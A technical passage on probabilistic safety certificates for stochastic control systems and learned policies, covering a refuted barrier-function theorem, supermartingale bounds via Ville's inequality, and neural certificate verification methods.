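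The result was attractive because it seemed to give safety with probability one without extreme control actions. Clark built further theorems on it, including one for controllers with noisy sensors. Simulations of agents avoiding one another seemed to confirm it, and at least five later papers by other researchers relied on it.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) were the first to question the theorem, in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*. They noticed that it contradicted *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021), whose results imply that a system can leave the safe region in finite time with positive probability. They also gave an example in which a controller obeys Clark's rule but the state can still leave the safe region.

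*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) then refuted the theorem with a simpler counterexample. Clark also wrote the original paper. The counterexample is a system with no control, whose state $x$ is a Brownian motion and which counts as safe while $x\ge0$. With $h=x$, the average rate of change $m$ is zero, so $m\ge-h$ holds wherever $h$ is positive. The theorem therefore implies that, with probability one, the path never becomes negative. But a Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative with probability one half at any later time. If it starts at 1, it has reached zero by time 1 with probability 0.32 and by time 100 with probability 0.92, and with probability one it eventually reaches zero and becomes negative.

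#### The gap in the proof

Clark's proof uses a level $\theta$ slightly above zero and divides time at the moments when $h$ crosses it. It compares $h$ with a simpler quantity $U$ that starts at $\theta$. $U$ stays constant except while $h$ is below $\theta$, when it has the same noise as $h$ and an average rate of change of $-\theta$, the lowest the rule allows there. $U$ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected future value never exceeds its present value, and a standard inequality shows that $U$ falls below $-\delta$ by time $t$ with probability at most $\theta t/\delta$. Since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily small, $h$ would almost surely never become negative if it always stayed at or above $U$.

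To show that $h$ stays above $U$, Clark used induction from each crossing to the next. This covers all of time only if there are finitely many crossings in any finite interval. But once a Brownian path touches $\theta$, it crosses that level infinitely often in every interval starting at that moment, however short. The crossing times in Clark's list are therefore all equal, as So and colleagues prove, and the induction never gets past the first touch.

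The size of the error follows from Tanaka's formula, a standard result that So and colleagues use for a different purpose. If $h$ starts at or above $\theta$, the correct comparison is

$$h_t\ \ge\ U_t-\tfrac12L_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the local time, a measure of how much the path has lingered at the level $\theta$. Clark's argument leaves out the last term. In the Brownian example this term does not vanish as $\theta$ shrinks, and it is large enough to carry $h$ below zero.

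#### The repaired condition

The second theorem in Clark's paper is about reciprocal control barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region, as $B=1/h$ does. The controller has to keep the average rate of change of $B$ at or below $\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is some increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The original proof relies on the same induction, but So and colleagues found another proof, so the theorem still holds. They include the local time in the comparison, where it adds a finite amount to $B$. This does not invalidate the proof, because $B$ would have to become infinite to reach the edge. In the other theorem, $h$ has to fall only from $\theta$ to zero, so a finite addition is enough to invalidate the argument.

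Writing the condition on $B=1/h$ in terms of $h$ gives a corrected rule for zero-control barrier functions:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{h}-h^2\alpha(h).$$

Clark's rule allowed $h$ to drift slowly towards zero. The corrected rule requires a push away from the edge that grows without limit as the system approaches it. In the Brownian example, the push must be about 100 at a distance of 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.001.

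It would be natural to conclude that unbounded control is what makes almost-sure safety possible. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* notes that the control has to be unbounded at the edge, but So and colleagues show that this is not sufficient. They consider pushes of the form

$$\frac{m}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\gamma}{h^{p}}$$

with $\gamma>0$. If $p<1$ and the noise does not fade out, the system reaches the edge with positive probability, although the push becomes infinite there. A push of $1/\sqrt h$, for example, is too weak. If $p>1$, or if $p=1$ and $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$, the system almost surely never reaches the edge. The borderline case, $\gamma=\tfrac12$, describes the distance between a two-dimensional Brownian motion and a fixed point, which the motion almost surely never hits. The corrected rule requires $\gamma$ to be about 1 near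 the edge, so it is stricter than necessary by a factor of two.

Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025) derive a similar push by a different method in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*. They consider only the runs of the uncontrolled system that happen to stay inside the safe region, then find the extra push that would make every run behave like these. For a Brownian motion between walls at 0 and $\ell$ over unlimited time, the push is $(\pi/\ell)\cot(\pi x/\ell)$, which is close to $1/x$ near the wall at 0. Nishimura and Hoshino had derived the same formula from a barrier function.

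Twice the push that Wang and colleagues' method prescribes also keeps the system between the walls, by the result of So and colleagues. Another controller may therefore work even if the actuators cannot produce the prescribed push. Wang and colleagues go too far when they say that every suitable controller would have to produce exactly this push, and that their method can therefore also show that no suitable controller exists.

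#### Limits of real controllers

Because no motor can push with unlimited force, Nishimura and Hoshino work through an example in which the total push cannot exceed 1. The noise strength is 0.1, and the state has to stay above 1. They certify that from any start above about 1.01, the state stays safe forever with probability at least 0.862. However, their proof covers only a single visit to the thin strip between 1 and 1.01, bounding the probability that the state crosses the edge at 1 before it leaves the strip on the other side. In their simulated case, a steady push towards the edge keeps bringing the state back to the strip. Each return carries some risk, and the probability of surviving every visit falls to zero as the visits accumulate. The system therefore fails with probability one, after roughly 40 units of time on average.

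Digital controllers have a further problem because they update their action only at intervals. Between two updates, Gaussian noise can move the system any distance with positive probability, so no push, however strong, can make a crossing impossible. Even if a controller could return a vehicle to the exact middle of its lane at every update, and the edges of the lane were five standard deviations of the noise away, the vehicle would still leave the lane with a probability of at least 5.7 in 10 million per interval. This is the same figure as for the Gaussian steering policy, but here the engineer cannot truncate the distribution, because it belongs to the noise and not the policy. Designers of such systems often aim to bound the violation probability instead. *Stochastic Safety-critical Control Compensating Safety Probability for Marine Vessel Tracking* (Matsuo, Nishimura and colleagues,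 2026) does this for a ship in wind and waves.

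## Proving a probability bound with a supermartingale

To bound a violation probability, an issuer has to account for every possible run, including very long ones. A supermartingale lets the issuer check single steps instead. For example, suppose a walker stands 10 steps from the edge of a cliff, on ground that extends without limit in the other direction. At each step, its policy samples a move away from the edge with probability 0.6 or towards it with probability 0.4. A run fails if the walker ever reaches the edge.

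### From a one-step check to a bound on the whole run

Let $x$ be the number of steps to the edge, and give each position the value $V(x)=(2/3)^x$. The value is 1 at the edge and about 0.0173 at the start. A step away multiplies it by $2/3$ and a step closer by $3/2$, so its expected value after one step is

$$0.6\cdot\tfrac23V(x)+0.4\cdot\tfrac32V(x)=0.4\,V(x)+0.6\,V(x)=V(x).$$

A function of the state is a certificate if it meets three conditions:

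1. It is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set $U$.
3. From every state outside $U$, its expected next value is no higher than its present value.

The violation probability from a start $s_0$ is then at most $V(s_0)$. To see why, freeze each run at the moment it enters $U$. A frozen value cannot rise, so the expected value after $T$ steps is still at most $V(s_0)$. Runs that have failed by then have a value of at least 1, and all others have a value of at least 0. The probability of having failed therefore cannot exceed the expected value:

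$$\Pr(\text{failure by step }T)\ \le\ \mathbb E[\text{frozen value at step }T]\ \le\ V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $T$, so the probability that the walker ever falls is at most 1.73 percent.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. For any nonnegative supermartingale $M_t$ and any level $\lambda>0$,

$$\Pr\big(\sup_{t} M_t\ge\lambda\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E[M_0]}{\lambda}.$$

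*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) compares Ville's inequality with Markov's, which gives the same bound but only for one fixed time. Ville's inequality therefore yields a joint chance constraint with the same bound that Markov's yields for an individual one.

Harold Kushner brought the idea into control theory in the 1960s. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares a supermartingale to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game and stresses that a condition on single steps gives results about whole paths. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, turned the idea into a method for safety verification. They call the function a barrier certificate; others call it a stochastic barrier function. The bound depends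 only on the ratio of the function's starting value to its lowest value on the unsafe set, so Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, leave both levels free and use the ratio as the bound.

For the walker, 1.73 percent is the exact probability. According to *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020), Ville's inequality becomes an equality if the expected value stays constant and the value itself tends to zero. Strictly, the value must also never jump past the level $\lambda$. The walker meets all these conditions. Each move takes it 0.2 steps farther from the edge on average, so the value tends to zero, and when the walker does reach the edge, the value is exactly 1.

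### Averaging over the action draw

For a sampling policy, the third condition averages over two kinds of chance:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\ \le\ V(s)\qquad\text{for every }s\notin U.$$

The outer sum is over the policy's possible actions, and the inner sum is over the environment's possible outcomes. The sums become integrals when actions and states are continuous. The walker's environment has been deterministic so far. If loose ground reverses one step in ten, the walker moves away with probability $0.6\cdot0.9+0.4\cdot0.1=0.58$, and the probability of a fall rises to $(0.42/0.58)^{10}$, or about 4 percent.

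Many published theorems have no outer sum because they cover only deterministic policies. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) make this restriction explicitly in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*. The issuer of a certificate for a sampling policy can still use such theorems by treating the action draw as part of the environment's randomness. If the policy uses the history, the state must include the history.

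The expected next value of $V$ must be computed by averaging $V$ over the possible actions, rather than by evaluating it after the average action. For $V(x)=0.1^x$, the expected next value is $0.6\cdot0.1+0.4\cdot10=4.06$ times the present value, so $0.1^x$ is not a certificate. Evaluating $V$ after the average action would miss this, because the walker's average step is 0.2 away from the edge and $V(x+0.2)$ is below $V(x)$ for any function that decreases with distance. That test would accept $0.1^x$ and wrongly bound the probability of a fall at one in 10 billion. The same error can occur when a controller with Gaussian noise is checked at its mean action.

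Checking only the likelier action is no better. A walker that always takes that action never falls, and a function that is 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere proves this. For the sampling policy, the same function breaks the third condition only at the position one step from the edge, where its value is 0 but its expected next value is 0.4.

A stronger certificate meets the third condition for each action separately. It covers every sampling policy, because an average of numbers that are at most $V(s)$ is also at most $V(s)$. Mallik and Žikelić call this the demonic case, but their example of it is wrong. In the example, a quantity $s$ starts between 2 and 3 and changes at each step by $a+u$ plus noise with mean −0.25. The policy picks $a$ between 0 and 0.6, and $u$ is an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125. They use a function that increases with $s$ to argue that, under every policy, $s$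 stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. But a policy that always picks $a=0.6$ raises $s$ by at least 0.1 per step on average, so the function's expected value also rises. The claim is also false, because this policy takes $s$ above 90 in nearly every run.

A certificate for a sampling policy also holds for the deterministic policy that always takes the action with the lowest expected next value of $V$. If the expected next value averaged over the sampling policy's actions is at most $V(s)$, then the lowest one is also at most $V(s)$. The action with the lowest expected next value need not be the one the sampling policy is most likely to choose.

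### Changing the temperature

The walker's odds of stepping away are $0.6/0.4=1.5$. If a softmax with temperature $\tau$ produces the action probabilities, it divides the log-odds by $\tau$, and the odds become $1.5^{1/\tau}$. Repeating the calculation with the new odds gives the certificate $1.5^{-x/\tau}$, which is again exact. From 10 steps away, the probability of a fall is

$$1.5^{-10/\tau}.$$

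The last column of the table gives the expected change, per step, of the original function $(2/3)^x$.

| How the walker chooses | Probability of stepping away | Probability of ever falling | Expected change of $(2/3)^x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier action | 1 | 0 | −33% |
| Temperature 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.85 in a million | −17% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 1.73% | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.55 | 13.2% | +4.1% |
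| Fair coin (the limit of high temperatures) | 0.50 | 100% | +8.3% |

At temperature 2 the original function rises on average, so it no longer proves a bound, and the true probability is more than seven times the certified one. At temperature 0.29 the function still meets all three conditions, so the bound of 1.73 percent holds, though it is about 20,000 times too high. But an issuer who certifies a probability of about one in a million for the walker at temperature 0.29 and then deploys it at temperature 1 understates the risk by a factor of about 20,000. The issuer has to check the third condition again after any change of temperature.

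Lower temperatures are safer here only because the more likely action is the safe one at every position. In the cruise-control example, a controller that always took the more likely action was certain to crash.

### Allowing a small rise over a limited horizon

Now suppose there is a wall 20 steps from the edge, and the walker stays where it is when it tries to step into the wall. It can no longer move away from the edge forever, so, like the drone in the corridor, it eventually fails with probability one, after about 49,000 steps on average. Therefore no certificate for an unlimited horizon can give a bound below 1 on the failure probability. The function $(2/3)^x$ is not a supermartingale at the wall, because its expected next value there is $0.6V+0.4\cdot\tfrac32V=1.2V$, a rise of $0.2\cdot(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.00006.

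Over a limited horizon such a rise is tolerable. Suppose the expected value may rise by at most $c$ per step. Then consider

$$M_t=V(s_t)+c\,(T-t).$$

The second term falls by $c$ at each step, which makes up for the permitted rise in the first, so $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale up to step $T$. It starts at $V(s_0)+cT$ and is at least 1 whenever a run enters $U$. By Ville's inequality,

$$\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T)\ \le\ V(s_0)+cT.$$

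For the walker with the wall and 1,000 steps, the bound is $0.0173+0.0601$, or 7.7 percent. The true probability is about 3.4 percent. Most of the gap arises because the bound adds $c$ for every step, but the walker is at the wall only about a third of the time.

In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) identify the same weakness in general. The constant $c$ has to cover the worst state in the safe region, however rarely the system visits it.

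Over 20,000 steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. A condition that Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review does better over long horizons. It permits a rise of at most $\beta(1-V(s))$, which shrinks as the value approaches 1. The expected value of $1-V$ then falls by a factor of at most $1-\beta$ per step, and the violation probability is at most

$$1-\big(1-V(s_0)\big)(1-\beta)^T.$$

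The walker meets this condition, again with $\beta$ of about 0.00006. The bound is 7.5 percent for 1,000 steps and about 70 percent for 20,000 steps. The true probability for 20,000 steps is about 34 percent.

The unlimited version suits systems that tend to move away from danger, or tasks that end. When the danger persists, the finite version is suitable, but the permitted rise $c$ has to shrink as the horizon $T$ grows. For example, keeping $cT$ below 1 percent over a million steps requires $c$ to be below one in 100 million.

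The walker without the wall can fall from every position, yet it has a 98.27 percent probability of never falling. It is a counterexample to Laurenti and Lahijanian's claim that, over an unlimited horizon, a system either can reach a region that it never leaves or has zero probability of staying safe. Their claim does hold for a bounded safe region with additive Gaussian noise, which is a common case in control.

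### The smallest certificate and the loose ones

Let $p(s)$ be the true probability of ever entering $U$ from state $s$. It is 1 on $U$. Outside $U$, $p(s)$ is the expected value of $p$ at the next state, so $p$ meets the third condition with equality. So $p$ is itself a certificate, and it is the smallest one because, by Ville's inequality, every certificate is at least $p$.

So if the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$, some function proves that bound. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives its conditions from the equation for $p$ in this way. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) establishes conditions of the same kind for continuous time and a finite horizon.

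With a limited horizon, the exact function also depends on the number of steps left. The walker can't fall in its first nine steps, but $(2/3)^x$ still gives 1.73 percent for those steps. Chen and colleagues describe how to compute the exact function backwards from the last step. That computation is rarely feasible when the state has many dimensions, so engineers search for simpler functions, such as polynomials or neural networks, that lie above the exact one.

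How far the bound lies above the true probability depends on the choice of function. For the walker without the wall, $k^x$ is a certificate for every $k$ from $2/3$ to 1. The bound is 35 percent with $k=0.9$ and 100 percent with $k=1$. Kushner found in a control example that the fastest-growing function that still met the condition gave the best bound. He advised tailoring the function to the system as far as possible.

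Laurenti and Lahijanian give a more extreme case. A point on a line starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and moves for 10 steps, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. It is safe between −1 and 1. The true probability that it leaves this region is below 2 percent, while a polynomial of degree four gives an upper bound of 17.25 percent. The simplest candidate, a function that is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside, gives no useful bound. A point at the edge of the region leaves it in one step with probability one half, so $c$ is 0.5 and the bound after 10 steps is 5.

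Third, the bound is loose because the method uses only the expected value of $V$. Mestres and colleagues point out that this wastes information when the designer knows more about the noise.

A certificate of 35 percent is thus no evidence that a policy is dangerous, and neither is a failed search for a better certificate. Evidence of danger must be a lower bound on the violation probability, such as the probability of a single path to failure. Mallik and Žikelić prove lower bounds with a second kind of function, whose expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target. If the target is the unsafe set, a high probability of reaching it shows that the policy is unsafe.

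### When the model is wrong

The expectation in the third condition comes from a model of the policy and the environment, so a small error in the model can invalidate the bound. For the walker without the wall, the certified 1.73 percent chance of falling assumes that it steps away with probability 0.6. If the true probability is 0.55, the chance of falling is 13.4 percent, and at 0.5 the walker is certain to fall.

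If the issuer knows a range for the uncertain number, one certificate can cover the whole range. The function $(9/11)^x$ meets the three conditions whenever the probability of stepping away is at least 0.55, so it certifies a bound of 13.4 percent for all such probabilities. The bound holds even if the probability changes from step to step within the range. Mallik and Žikelić generalise this approach to functions that depend on both the state and the unknown numbers, which gives a tighter bound where those numbers are favourable.

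An issuer who knows only the size of the error can use the finite-horizon version. First cap $V$ at 1, which preserves the three conditions. If the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\delta$, the true expected next value exceeds the modelled one by at most $\delta$. The violation probability over $T$ steps is then at most

$$V(s_0)+\delta T.$$

With $\delta=0.001$, 100 steps add 10 percentage points to the bound. This is very cautious, because it assumes that every error pushes the system towards failure in the worst possible way. If a walker steps away with probability 0.599 instead of 0.6, its true probability of falling is only 1.81 percent, even over unlimited time.

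Simplifying the model can also make the bound too low. Suppose an engineer replaces the walk with a continuous Brownian motion that has the same mean and variance per step. The exact probability that the Brownian motion reaches the edge is $e^{-2\cdot0.2\cdot10/0.96}$, or 1.55 percent, but the walker's true probability is 1.73 percent. Neustroev and colleagues warn about the opposite substitution, because a proof for a discrete-time version of a system gives no formal guarantee for the continuous original. For example, a Brownian motion that starts at 1 is below zero at time 1 with probability 0.16, but has touched zero by then with probability 0.32.

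*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that in deployment the mismatch may come from a changed environment, a shift in the data or physical effects that the designer left out, and it proposes testing the third condition on live data. A violation invalidates the proof but does not mean that the system has become dangerous. If the walker's probability of stepping away drops to 0.59, the function $(2/3)^x$ violates the condition at every position, but the true probability of a fall rises only to 2.6 percent.

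## Finding and checking a certificate for a learned policy

The function $(2/3)^x$ was easy to find because the walker has one coordinate and a simple rule. When a neural network chooses the actions, nobody can work out a suitable function by hand, so engineers train a second network as a candidate for $V$ and have a program check the conditions. A bad training run wastes time, but only an error in the check can produce a false certificate.

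### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train such functions for tasks in which a system has to reach a target and avoid an unsafe set on the way. For a permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function $V$ that meets four conditions:

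1. It is never negative.
2. It is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. It is at least $1/\varepsilon$ at every unsafe state.
4. From every state outside the target where $V\le1/\varepsilon$, its expected next value is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount $d>0$.

From every starting state, the system then has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. Apart from the scale, the first three conditions are those of an ordinary certificate, and Ville's inequality again limits the probability of failure to $\varepsilon$. The fourth is stricter because it requires the value to fall by $d$ on average at each step. Since the value cannot drop below zero, this cannot continue forever, so each run almost surely reaches the target or the level $1/\varepsilon$, after at most $1/d$ steps on average.

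The guarantee covers a run only until it reaches the target, so a run that then enters the unsafe set still counts as a success. If the episode continues after arrival, the issuer can drop the target and set $d=0$, which recovers the ordinary bound over an unlimited horizon. Neustroev and colleagues instead add conditions that bound the probability of staying in the target. With an unsafe set, no version of this function can prove safety with probability one, because $1/\varepsilon$ would have to be infinite.

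### The train-and-verify loop

Žikelić and colleagues search for the policy and its certificate together:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. Train $V$ on a finite set of states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition. Estimate expected next values from samples. The policy's weights may change in this step too.
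3. Check the conditions over the whole state space, cell by cell.
4. If the check fails, add the offending states to the training set, make the grid finer and go back to step 2. Stop when the check succeeds or time runs out.

The program uses interval arithmetic to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states. It feeds a whole cell through the network at once and gets bounds on $V$ over that cell. The fourth condition is harder to check because it contains an average over the noise. The program divides the noise into small cells too, bounds $V$ from above in each, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) introduced this calculation because an average over sampled noise would give only a statistical bound.

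The program does this only at grid points, so it needs an argument that covers the states between them. The argument uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants of $V$, the policy $\pi$ and the equations of motion $f$, and let every state lie within a distance $r$ of some grid point. At each relevant grid point $\tilde x$, with noise $w$, the program checks that

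$$\mathbb E\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),w))\big]\ <\ V(\tilde x)-rK,\qquad K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

If a state $x$ is within $r$ of $\tilde x$, its value $V(x)$ may be lower than $V(\tilde x)$ by up to $L_Vr$. Its action differs by at most $L_\pi r$, so the next state differs by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)r$ and the expected next value by at most $L_VL_f(1+L_\pi)r$. The two errors add up to at most $rK$, so if the expected fall at $\tilde x$ is more than $rK$, the value also falls in expectation at $x$. With $L_V=2$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=3$, for example, $K$ is 10, and a grid with $r=0.01$ requires a fall of more than 0.1 at every relevant grid point.

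### What the loop has certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks, each with only two state variables. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each search had a three-hour limit. The table gives the highest certified probability of reaching the target safely. The second column is for a simpler method that trains a function for reaching the target, then works out what that function implies about safety. The last two columns are for runs that started from a policy with a fifth of the usual initial training.

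| Task | Full loop | Safety considered afterwards | Weak policy, left unchanged | Weak policy, retrained in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | Failed | 80.9% |

The loop can therefore repair some policies that it cannot certify as they are. For the linear system, the repaired policy had a better figure than the policy that had more initial training, so the figures partly reflect how each search happened to go.

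They probably also understate how safe these policies are. In the linear system, every starting state is within 0.05 of the target and at least 1.15 from the unsafe set, and the noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. A competent controller should almost never fail there, so most of the 6.7-point shortfall from 100% probably comes from slack in the proof.

Removing that slack requires a fine grid. To certify 99 percent for the linear system, $V$ must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 over a distance of 1.15, so $L_V$ is at least 86. Since $L_f=1$ here, $K$ is at least 172. Near the starting states $V$ is at most 1 and cannot fall by more than 1, so $r$ must be below $1/172$, and a square grid over the state space needs about 270,000 points. At 99.9 percent it needs 27 million. Each additional nine multiplies the number of points by 100, or by 10,000 in a system with four state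 variables. This calculation assumes a uniform grid and one Lipschitz constant for the whole space. A program that refines only the difficult cells can use fewer points.

### From a noisy environment to a sampling policy

In the published loop, the network is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the environment. The same is true of the methods of Lechner and colleagues and Neustroev and colleagues. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also verify deterministic networks, but with faulty actuators that sometimes skip an action or carry it out twice. The table compares these methods with three others explained in the rest of this section.

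| Method | Policy | Randomness elsewhere | Claim | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Deterministic network | Noise | Probability of reaching the target safely, no time limit | Two state variables |
| Lechner and colleagues | Deterministic network | Noise | Convergence to a stable region with probability one | Two control tasks |
| Neustroev and colleagues | Deterministic, given in advance | Noise in continuous time | Probability of reaching the target safely, and of staying | Include a pendulum |
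| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Deterministic network | Actuator faults | Violation probability over a finite horizon | Cart-pole and pendulum |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Network that samples from a softmax | None | Violation probability over a finite horizon | At most four state variables and 20 steps |
| Abate and colleagues | May sample, but deterministic in the tests | Noise | Temporal requirements with probability one | Grid of 400 cells |
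| Mallik and Žikelić | One deterministic policy, or all of them | Noise and unknown constants | Probability bound, no time limit | One state variable |

Extending the method from a deterministic policy to one with Gaussian noise of fixed strength needs only a small change: the issuer counts the policy's noise as part of $w$ and averages over it too. $K$ stays the same, because for the same noise draw the actions at two nearby states differ only as much as their means do. If the network also outputs the noise strength, then for a single action variable $L_\pi$ grows by about 0.8 times the Lipschitz constant of that output (0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian draw). The theorem assumes that the state stays within a bounded region, so the issuer has to truncate the noise or count every exit from the region as a failure.

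A softmax over separate actions needs a new term. For a fixed random number, the sampled action can jump from "brake" to "accelerate" between two neighbouring states, and the original argument doesn't allow such jumps. The issuer can avoid them by averaging over the actions explicitly. Let $G$ be the largest difference that the choice of action makes to the expected next value of $V$, and let $L_P$ limit how fast the action probabilities change with the state, measured by the total probability that moves from some actions to others. The constant in the grid check becomes

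$$K=L_V(L_f+1)+L_P\,G.$$

With two actions and temperature $\tau$, $L_P$ is at most $L_z/(4\tau)$, where $L_z$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. Halving the temperature doubles this bound. A controller that always takes the more likely action has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a policy that samples is easier to certify in this respect.

### Interval abstraction of a sampling policy

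Bacci and Parker's method of 2022 deals with the softmax directly. It groups the states into regions and follows the regions forward from the start:

1. For each region, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action anywhere in the region.
2. The softmax turns these limits into an interval for each action's probability. An action is most likely when its own score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest.
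3. If an interval is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the region and repeats the first two steps.
4. For each action, the program computes a region that contains every possible next state, and continues from there up to the horizon.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. A standard algorithm works backwards from the last step, using the worst subregion and the worst probabilities the intervals allow at each step. This gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation from every starting state.

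Suppose that in some region the score for accelerating lies between 0 and 0.4, and the score for braking between 1 and 1.4. The probability of accelerating is then between 20 and 35 percent. If the only way to crash is to accelerate seven times in a row, and the same bounds hold in every region along the way, the probability of a crash is between 0.001 and 0.07 percent, a nearly sixtyfold range. Small uncertainties about single steps grow quickly with the horizon. With two actions, the program could get a tighter interval by bounding the difference between the scores, because separate bounds don't account for the fact that both scores may rise together.

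The shape of the regions also affects the bound. In one benchmark, a ball must keep bouncing for 20 steps, and a paddle can either hit it or not. Using octagonal regions, Bacci and Parker proved in 33 minutes that the probability of failure is zero. Rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 in about the same time, because large rectangles overlapped the unsafe region. In both runs, the program saved time by merging regions that lay inside earlier ones. Without merging, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

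Computing the cruise-control bound of 0.031 over seven steps took two and a half hours and almost 17,000 regions. For a pendulum with three possible actions, the bound was 0.057 over six steps, and attempts at a finer analysis ran out of time. These horizons were typically the longest that the program could handle in three hours, with networks of two hidden layers and at most 64 units per layer. The method assumes known equations and finitely many actions. Bacci and Parker note that discrete randomness, such as actuator faults, could be added to it.

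An issuer could use the same intervals to check a supermartingale, which would remove the limit on the horizon. Suppose that, from every state in the region above, $V$ is at most 3 after accelerating and at most 1 after braking. The expected next value is then at most $0.354\cdot3+0.646\cdot1$, or about 1.71. If $V$ is at least 1.8 throughout the region, its expected value falls by at least 0.09 there.

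### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces functions of the state, such as the value function $V^\pi(s)$. This is the expected total reward, discounted by $\gamma$, from following policy $\pi$ starting in state $s$. Abate and colleagues show that, with suitable rewards, the value function can serve as a certificate.

The simplest case is a policy that has to keep returning to a target. It gets a reward of 1 for each step there and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, the value now is $\gamma$ times the expected value at the next step, so the expected next value is higher than the present one. The function

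$$W(s)=\frac1{1-\gamma}-V^\pi(s)$$

is never negative and falls on average until the system reaches the target. If the expected time to get there is at most $H$ steps, the fall per step is at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$.

Abate and colleagues extend this to all requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "visit A and B again and again and never enter a hole". Their theorems cover policies that sample their actions, but can only be used to prove that a requirement holds with probability one. The proof also requires a set of states that the system almost surely never leaves, which must be found by other methods.

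The tests used a 20-by-20 grid on which a third of the moves do not go as intended. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues took one deterministic policy that meets it almost surely and one that does not. They calculated the value functions exactly, and the check accepted every policy that meets its requirement almost surely and rejected all the others. Larger systems would need a neural network to approximate the value function, which Abate and colleagues have not yet tried. The margin for error in that approximation can be small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, the guaranteed decrease is 0.0037 per step, while the values can reach 100.

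A value function can also bound a small violation probability. If the reward is 1 on first entering the unsafe set and there is no discounting, the value function equals the violation probability, which is the smallest possible certificate. Many training methods discount, however. The expected next value is then $V^\pi(s)/\gamma$, so the value function fails the supermartingale condition wherever it is positive. But $\gamma^tV^\pi(s_t)$ stays constant on average until the first failure, so by Ville's inequality the violation probability over $T$ steps is at most $V^\pi(s_0)/\gamma^T$. For $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $\gamma^T$ multiplies the bound by 2.7 over 100 steps and by about 23,000 over 1,000, so the bound is useful only for short episodes.

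### Certificates for models with unknown constants

Mallik and Žikelić treat unknown constants, such as a failure rate, as extra state variables that never change. Any method for ordinary certificates then applies to the enlarged state. Their program searches for polynomial certificates. It also divides the range of the constants into boxes and proves, for each box, either that the requirement can be met or that it cannot. The system and the policy must be polynomial too, which excludes most neural networks. An issuer can still cover a learned policy with a certificate that holds for every action. If the proof shows only that a good policy exists, that policy may depend on the unknown constants, as the safe manoeuvre does for the car with one broken brake.

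The tests used three versions of a one-dimensional random walk. In two of them, the program settled 87.5 percent of the range of the constants within three minutes. In the third, it settled 85 percent but could not reach 87.5 percent in 15 minutes. A valid certificate can still give a bound too loose to be of much practical use. In one example, the function falls by only about $2\cdot10^{-14}$ per step, so the bound on the expected time to reach the target is trillions of steps, although every run arrives within 880.

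### Errors to look for

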